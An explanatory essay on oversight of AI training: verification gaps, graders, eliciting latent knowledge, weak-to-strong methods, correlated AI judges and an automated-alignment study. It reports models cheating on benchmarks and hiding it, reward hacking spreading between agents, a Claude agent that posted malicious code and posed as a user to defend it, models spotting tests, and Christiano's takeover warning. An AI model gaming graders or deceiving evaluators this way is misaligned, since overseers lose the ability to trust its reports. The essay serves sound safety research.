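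A model can improve itself in such a loop only if it recognizes good answers more reliably than it writes them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) states the condition for problems with one correct answer. Let $\text{Acc}_{\text{gen}}$ be the chance that a single answer is correct, and $\text{Acc}_{\text{ver}}(n)$ the chance that the judge picks a correct answer from $n$ attempts. A generation–verification gap exists when

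$$\text{Acc}_{\text{ver}}(n) > \text{Acc}_{\text{gen}}$$

*Mind the Gap* (2024) extends the idea to answers of varying quality. It stresses that the model must produce different answers, because even a perfect judge has nothing to choose from if the model always writes the same one.

People seem to have a gap between their ability to write answers and their ability to judge them. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike, the former co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, estimated that for the workers in OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, this gap was equivalent to increasing pretraining compute by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000.

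A simple calculation shows how a loop with or without the gap develops. In each round, a model writes programs, a judge accepts some of them, and the model trains to reproduce those. The odds of a sound program are then multiplied by the ratio between the judge's acceptance rates for sound and leaky programs. If those rates stay fixed, a model that starts with half its programs sound changes as follows:

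| Judge accepts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of sound, 30% of leaky | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% |
| 60% of sound, 60% of leaky | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% of sound, 80% of leaky | 50% | 43% | 36% | 30% |

In the bottom row, the share of programs the judge accepts rises each round, from 70% at the start to 74% at the end. A developer watching only the acceptance rate would conclude that the model was improving.

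Training a model on its own majority vote can reinforce its mistakes. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* found that a model's most common answer was right more often than a single answer on three test datasets, so the vote can serve as a training signal. But when the most common answer is wrong, the vote picks it, as it does with human annotators, and training then makes it more common. A model's confidence can also be unreliable. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that pretrained models' probabilities can match their accuracy fairly well, but that training for helpfulness can disturb this match, which harms repeated self-improvement.

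Repeated training on a model's own output also narrows the range of its answers. If 1% of answers use an unusual but sound approach, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A model that fits such a sample exactly will lose the approach permanently. Huang and colleagues cite several studies that measured such losses, especially on creative tasks. In one, adding fresh data slowed the decline but did not stop it.

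### Proof checkers and software tests

A program that checks answers makes the gap as wide as possible. A proof checker accepts every valid proof in its formal language and rejects every invalid one, no matter how long or obscure the proof is. In the table above, it would reach 100% after one round, provided the model sometimes finds a valid proof. It needs no annotators, so a developer can generate as many correct labels as the computing budget allows.

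Automatic checking helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics. Elasky and colleagues observe that models rival the best people in fields where a program can check the result, but lag behind in creative writing and experimental design. Automatic checks also help after training, since a system can make thousands of attempts and keep one that passes.

Some checks in mathematics are weaker. The program that Kenton and colleagues used compares only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning can pass. A formal proof avoids this problem, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Software tests are weaker still, because they cover only the cases someone thought of. A program that passes every refund test may still leak card numbers if no test checks for leaks.

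Formal methods can help with less tidy tasks if the developer can state rules for them. *FormalJudge* (2026) uses a language model to extract simple facts from the record of an agent's work, such as whether a file the agent claims to have written exists. A logic solver then checks whether those facts break a rule. In tests on deceptive agents, AI judges became less accurate as the agents grew larger, and the formal method's lead over the best judge widened. The method still depends on a model to extract the facts correctly and on people to write the rules.

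### Models that game their graders

Once a check decides the reward, a model may find ways to pass it without doing the task. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 frontier models 23 cybersecurity problems under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the problems without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test system's files. Strict instructions with a warning of automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under such prompts, and others switched from searching the web to probing the test system, which is harder to spot.

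Asking models whether they cheated cannot replace an audit. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found cheating in all five frontier models it tested on similar tasks, and that most of them did not admit it when asked.

Cheating rates now differ widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures below are from late 2026. Those for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 come from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

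| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The best results suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating, at least in scenarios like these. But even a rate of 0.8% would put 8,000 false successes into a training set of a million runs. Cheating may also have effects beyond the task, as InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

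Researchers can count only the cheating they detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in programming tasks in a way that lets a program detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count for the planted loopholes but does not cover those that agents find on their own.

Loops with several agents have a further weakness, because agents copy each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Rejection did not stop the cheating, since 34% still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject the cheat. A developer who runs an attacker, a learner and a critic with a shared record should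 therefore remove rejected cheats from that record as well as penalizing them.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, gave a much broader warning in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him as saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His argument starts with training, which he says rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. More capable models find more ways to get those scores. One of his examples was a Claude agent in a UK government test that posted malicious code to a public project. When the maintainer objected, the agent created a second identity, posing as a user, to argue that the change was reasonable. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano also said models can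 detect when someone is testing them and adjust to what the evaluator seems to want.

In an interview that month (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said that fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. The measurements above support his premise that models game their graders, but they can't confirm or refute his estimate of when this could lead to a takeover, which is a personal judgement.

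### Better labels and weak-to-strong training together

Leike argues that scalable oversight and weak-to-strong training could each solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly, and that developers will probably combine them. For example, people could compare answers with a critic's help, and a strong model could then learn a reward model from their choices using the best weak-to-strong method. It could also learn from verdicts on debates, or from judgements of the smallest parts of a divided task. Where judging an answer is no easier than producing one, developers would have to rely more on weak-to-strong generalization.

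Leike roughly estimates how much each method could contribute to aligning a model trained with 10,000 times the compute of a human-level one. Simple weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of 10, and the fact that judging work is easier than producing it might cover another 10 to 100. Critics and similar methods would have to cover the remaining 10 to 100. He calls the 10,000-fold target a rough guess with sizeable error bars.

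Better labels also reduce the amount of data needed for later training. Under the data requirement for DPO with random flips, lowering the flip rate from 30% to 20% cuts the number of comparisons needed by a factor of 2.25. That gain can disappear if the help annotators receive changes which labels are wrong. Suppose unaided annotators misjudge 300 of 1,000 pairs at random, while annotators with a critic misjudge only 100, all of them pairs where the critic overlooks the same kind of leak. There are fewer errors, but they now follow a rule that a student can learn.

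*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) added debate to the standard weak-to-strong experiment. Two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models took opposite sides on whether an answer to a science question was right and revised their arguments over several rounds. The weak supervisor read the final arguments and labelled the answer, and the strong student trained on those labels. This method relies on the weak model being able to tell which argument is better, an ability Elasky and colleagues found missing in their two smallest judges.

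*EnsemW2S* (2025) improves the supervisor by combining the predictions of several weak models. It trains them one after another, giving more weight to the tokens that earlier models got wrong. Standard methods of this type require each model to be right more than half the time, which small models can't manage on hard tasks. *EnsemW2S* requires only that each new model make fewer weighted errors than it did before fine-tuning, and proves that the bound on the ensemble's training error then falls exponentially as models are added. But that error is measured on examples with correct labels, so the proof doesn't rule out all the weak models making the same mistake on harder tasks.

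Leike is wary of relying on weak-to-strong training alone, because on tasks nobody can check it requires a "leap of faith on generalization". A very capable model might recognize those tasks and choose to misbehave on them. He would prefer to use weak-to-strong training to check a model trained another way. The developer would train the main model with critics or debate, train a separate reward model from human labels with a weak-to-strong method, and look for answers on which the two disagree. Leike also suggests asking the same question in different ways, or comparing an answer to a whole task with answers to its parts, since each added check makes a consistent lie harder to maintain. He notes that OpenAI had not yet studied how well a weak-to-strong reward model holds up when another model optimizes against it.

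## Judging a trained model whose answers nobody can grade

However a developer combines these methods, somebody eventually has to decide whether the trained model is good enough to use. On hard tasks the labels cannot settle this, because a model that reports the truth and a model that predicts what annotators would approve can fit them equally well. The argument has three premises:

1. A label records what the annotator believes about an item.
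2. Where the annotator is right, the true answer and the approved answer are the same.
3. Where the annotator is wrong, the approved answer matches the label and the true answer does not.

A score computed from the labels alone can therefore tie the two models or favour the one that predicts approval. It can never favour the one that reports the truth. Suppose annotators have labelled 1,000 payment programs:

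| Program | Number | Truth | Label | Truth-reporting model | Approval-predicting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy, no leak | 500 | Sound | Sound | Sound | Sound |
| Untidy, obvious leak | 300 | Leaky | Leaky | Leaky | Leaky |
| Tidy, hidden leak | 150 | Leaky | Sound | Leaky | Sound |
| Untidy, unusual but safe design | 50 | Sound | Leaky | Sound | Leaky |

The truth-reporting model is right about every program but agrees with only 800 labels, while the approval-predicting model agrees with all 1,000 labels but is wrong about 200 programs. If each model gives its answers 99% probability, the truth-reporting model has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.93 and the other has 0.01, so training favours predicting approval. A careful developer might train only on the programs that annotators can judge reliably, those in the top two rows. Both models then have a loss of 0.01, and no other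 loss function could separate them on those labels, because they give identical answers.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its name. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people pick plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the footage looks fine. To predict that footage, the network must have represented the tampering somewhere. The developer therefore trains an extra part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People can supply answers only for plans they understand. Those answers will fit both a reporter that translates the network's representation of events into human terms and one that works out what a person would conclude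 from the footage.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two formal results. If the annotator's mistakes in training follow a pattern that a model can learn, every model that is optimal for the training objective in all circumstances will predict the annotator's verdict rather than the truth. If the annotator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either a model that predicts the annotator's verdict or one that reports the truth. The second proof covers training methods that do not favor any one of several equally capable models, so it does not rule out a method that inspects the network or has a built-in bias toward the truth.

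Weak-to-strong generalization is compatible with both results. The students that beat their supervisors were not optimal in this sense, because their training stopped early or they could not represent all of the supervisor's errors.

Friedl and colleagues also distinguish honesty from truth. An honest model gives the answer that is most probable according to its own picture of the world. A weather model that receives only temperature, rainfall and wind speed could be honest about whether the sun shone and still be wrong. Honest answers are reliably true only if the model is capable enough and has enough information, so making a model honest would not by itself make its answers correct.

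### Reasons to expect the truth anyway

These arguments do not prove that training will produce the approval-predicting model, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which of the two models training would find. They test each proposed solution by looking for any conceivable case in which it fails, so their objections show that a method is not guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in practice.

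A penalty on complexity may favour a reporter that tells the truth, but for a large enough network it could favour one that predicts the annotator's approval. Telling the truth only requires translating the network's concepts into human ones, while predicting approval requires a working model of how the annotator reasons. The annotator's reasoning has a fixed complexity, whereas the translation becomes more complicated as the network's concepts move further from human ones. The problem is worse for language models, because pretraining on human writing has already taught them a lot about what people would say.

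Christiano and colleagues see more hope in penalizing computing time. The network has already computed what happened, so a truthful reporter can look up the answer, while the other kind has to reason through the footage as a person would. The truthful reporter is faster only if the training questions make that reasoning slow, and nobody has yet described a dataset that guarantees this.

Another reply is that pretrained networks probably already have a concept of correctness. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can find, without labels, directions in a network's activations that track truth. But the networks probably also have a concept of what annotators approve, and systematic label errors make that concept fit the labels better, just as tidiness fitted better than soundness in the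 earlier example.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model on labels of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight behind each one was, and then asking it after training for answers an ideal evaluator would approve. A developer could mark some labels as coming from a hurried programmer and others from a security expert. But no training label comes from an ideal evaluator, so a model that takes "ideal" to mean "whatever the best expert so far would approve" fits the data equally well.

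Consistency checks use no labels at all. Canavan and colleagues tested one called contrast-consistent search. It presents a claim to the model twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and fits a probe that gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being correct. The loss is

$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The left term is zero when the probabilities add up to one, and the right term is zero when one of them is zero. For the claim that a program is sound, a probe that tracks soundness gives 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, so its loss is zero. A probe that tracks tidy comments also has zero loss. Canavan and colleagues found that this happens with real data. On a set of political claims, most methods separated left-leaning from right-leaning claims better than true from false ones, even when the prompt asked about truth.

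A developer can also compare answers across situations. If two nearly identical plans both involve tampering but only one leaves visible signs of it, a reporter that mentions tampering only in the visible case is probably predicting approval. Christiano and colleagues object that a model under this pressure could learn to keep its false answers consistent. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a related proposal to reward a reporter for giving different answers about two worlds that look the same on camera. A reporter could earn that reward without becoming truthful, by varying some detail that nobody checks.

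The most direct way to tell the two models apart is to pay for a few correct labels on items that ordinary annotators get wrong. If a security team spends a week on each of 20 tidy programs with hidden leaks, the truth-reporting model in the table will get all 20 right and the other will get none. But a model that predicts the security team's verdict also fits these labels, and it will be wrong wherever the team would be. Christiano and colleagues extend this argument to annotators with powerful AI assistants and find the same problem whenever the network has information that even assisted people could not find out.

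Expensive labels therefore let a developer tell the two models apart on more tasks, but not on all of them. If the developer checks only short programs, a model could learn to report the truth about those and predict ordinary approval for long ones. A random sample from the real workload avoids this, although in the example above 100 random programs would include only about 15 with hidden leaks.

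### Good behaviour where the supervisor can check

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, tested whether strong models behave well in cases their weak supervisor understands and worse in others. They used weak models to train stronger ones to be harmless, alongside a competing goal such as helpfulness. Some loss of harmlessness was expected because of this conflict. In almost all experiments, part of the loss occurred in cases that the strong model knew enough to judge correctly but its supervisor did not. The problem grew with the gap in ability, and passing the supervision through an intermediate model only partly reduced it.

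The paper calls this deception, but the results can be explained without any intention to deceive. A supervisor's labels give the least guidance on questions beyond the supervisor's knowledge, so a competing goal can most easily change the model's answers there. The consequence for a developer is similar either way, since the supervisor's own spot checks would miss these failures.

### When one model judges another

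People cannot read every answer, so developers often use one model to grade another. The grades are much less useful if both models make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build their measure of similarity on an older one called error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

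Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. If a model and its judge are each right on about 90% of yes-or-no questions, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.94, then κ is 0.67 and both are wrong on 7% of questions. The judge therefore approves 70% of the model's wrong answers. A judge with the same accuracy but independent errors would approve only 10% of them.

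Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for the probability each model gives to each wrong option. They had nine models, without access to the correct answers, judge 39 other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, because good models tend to resemble good judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

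Across 130 models, the more accurate ones also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that trend has continued, AI judges are becoming less independent just as people rely on them more. The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions answered by models that are now old, and it does not show why their mistakes are similar.

A weak model is also a less useful teacher when its errors are similar to the student's. In 12 pairings of weak supervisors and strong students, the students improved more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. After training, they correctly answered 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right but a strong model trained on correct labels got wrong. The students had therefore learned something new from the labels, which also drew out what they already knew.

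### Easy-to-hard tests, audits and probes

A developer can test generalization directly by training on easy items and testing on harder ones whose answers are known. For the payment programs, the developer could train on programs of up to 1,000 lines, which annotators can judge, and test on much longer ones with planted leaks. If accuracy stays level as length increases, there is more reason to expect it to hold for programs slightly longer than those tested.

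Canavan and colleagues ran an extreme form of this test. They fitted a probe on labelled comparisons of which number is larger, then used it on harder tasks such as school mathematics. Methods of this kind did well on mathematics under ideal conditions but worse on the datasets with conspicuous misleading features. On the mixture of mathematics and political opinions, many assigned as much confidence to the opinions as to the mathematics. A developer without known answers would have no sign of these failures.

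Held-out benchmarks check whether an improvement extends beyond the tests used during development. A good result is stronger evidence that it does when the held-out test differs more from those tests. Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways a held-out test can be new: it can have new scenarios, such as unseen games; a new domain, such as a different dataset; or a new format, such as moving a test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in text the model reads) from ordinary questions to an agent with tools.

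Some failures appear only in longer conversations. In Petri, an open-source auditing tool, an auditor model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test over several turns. A judge model then scores the worst behaviour in the transcript. The number of conversations limits what an audit can establish. If 300 independent conversations contain no failure, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate in conversations like these is below 1%. But if the judge detects only 30% of failures, as in the example of shared errors above, the upper bound rises to about 3.3%. A model in wide use could still produce many thousands of failures at either rate.

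Probes offer evidence that does not depend on the model's output. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tested them on models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers usually recovered the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one, and the best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. However, the researchers had created these errors and knew what triggered them, and a model that errs because of a real misunderstanding may contain no correct answer for a probe to find.

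| Test | What a pass supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items to hard ones | Training carried over to the hardest items with known answers | Harder items, and misleading features that appear only there |
| Held-out benchmark | The gain is not specific to the development tests | Failures that no benchmark covers |
| Audit over many turns | Failures are rare in the situations the auditor tries | Very rare failures, failures the judge misses, and models that recognize a test |
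| Probe | The network contains a signal that matches the truth on known items | Whether the model's answers use that signal, and whether it matches the truth elsewhere |

### Anthropic's study of automated researchers

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported the largest attempt so far to have AI agents improve alignment and then check the result with several of these tests. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks can measure: sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one processor, and the search lasted up to 48 hours. The agents could not use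 a stronger model's outputs as training data.

The score resembles PGR, with a perfect benchmark result as the ceiling. For each of three to five benchmarks, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. This was a sensible precaution, because they found that gains from optimizing against a single benchmark did not generalize.

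Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method with the best held-out score for each failure and tested it further. These methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced bad behaviour in almost all the Petri audits of one, three and five turns. The results carried over better than those of Anthropic's earlier experiment with weak supervisors. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the methods from that experiment tended to exploit quirks of particular models and datasets.

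The claim that the methods preserved general ability allows for sizeable losses. The researchers rejected a method only if its score on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following fell clearly below the original model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a score had to drop by roughly 11 to 13 percentage points to meet that standard. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A developer who wanted to detect such losses reliably would need a larger test.

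For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours to propose methods, and they produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. For deception, Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. But the human figure is an average over six people's proposals, and the same summary puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at 20%.

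Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, and a second attempt might have fixed this. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy measurements. In a separate comparison that better measures the value of human guidance, agents that started from a human idea did no better, over 30 runs, than agents that chose their own direction.

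The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's score on a Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 had been optimizing that score, so this result was not independently checked, unlike the results for the smaller models. The researchers also did not test whether any of the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

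### What benchmarks leave out

People can build a benchmark for a failure only once they can recognize it. Benchmarks therefore cover the kinds of leak that people know how to find and leave out the tidy program whose leak nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is new or too rare to measure. They add that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment far slower than their 30-minute runs.

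Anthropic calls the results early signs that automated alignment training could become practical in the near term. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues for optimism more broadly, because much alignment research consists of ordinary experiments, which people have a good record of evaluating, and automating those experiments could help with the rest. It presents conceptual research as probably a harder case, since the main check there is for people to think about it. Some researchers are also encouraged by the behaviour of existing models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic describes most current language models as pretty well aligned, but he still considers alignment unsolved.

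Part of the sceptical case comes from *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute wrote a few months before the study. The concerns it raises about hard judgements and correlated evidence apply directly to the decision to deploy a model. Passing two tests means little more than passing one if both miss the same dangerous models. Agents built on the same model could easily design tests that miss the same problems, and people reviewing a large body of their work might not notice.

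In most sciences, later results expose mistakes. But *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that the most direct test of a dangerous system, letting it act, is also the least safe. Developers must therefore rely on indirect tests, and it is harder to know whether those measure the right thing. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike said that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. Hubinger agreed that overseeing systems smarter than people is the crucial problem.

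Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, accepts that agents will soon be good at finding training methods that raise a given score, and would therefore put more effort into deciding what to score. If developers know more about how to train an aligned model than about how to measure whether a model is aligned, optimizing the best available measure could give worse results than following their best judgement about training.

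The two sides disagree mainly about whether reducing measurable failures will also reduce those that can't be measured. Experiments could answer part of this question. A developer could have agents optimize against nine of the ten failures, then measure whether the tenth also decreased. Chen and colleagues note that reducing one failure can make another worse, so the tenth could instead increase.
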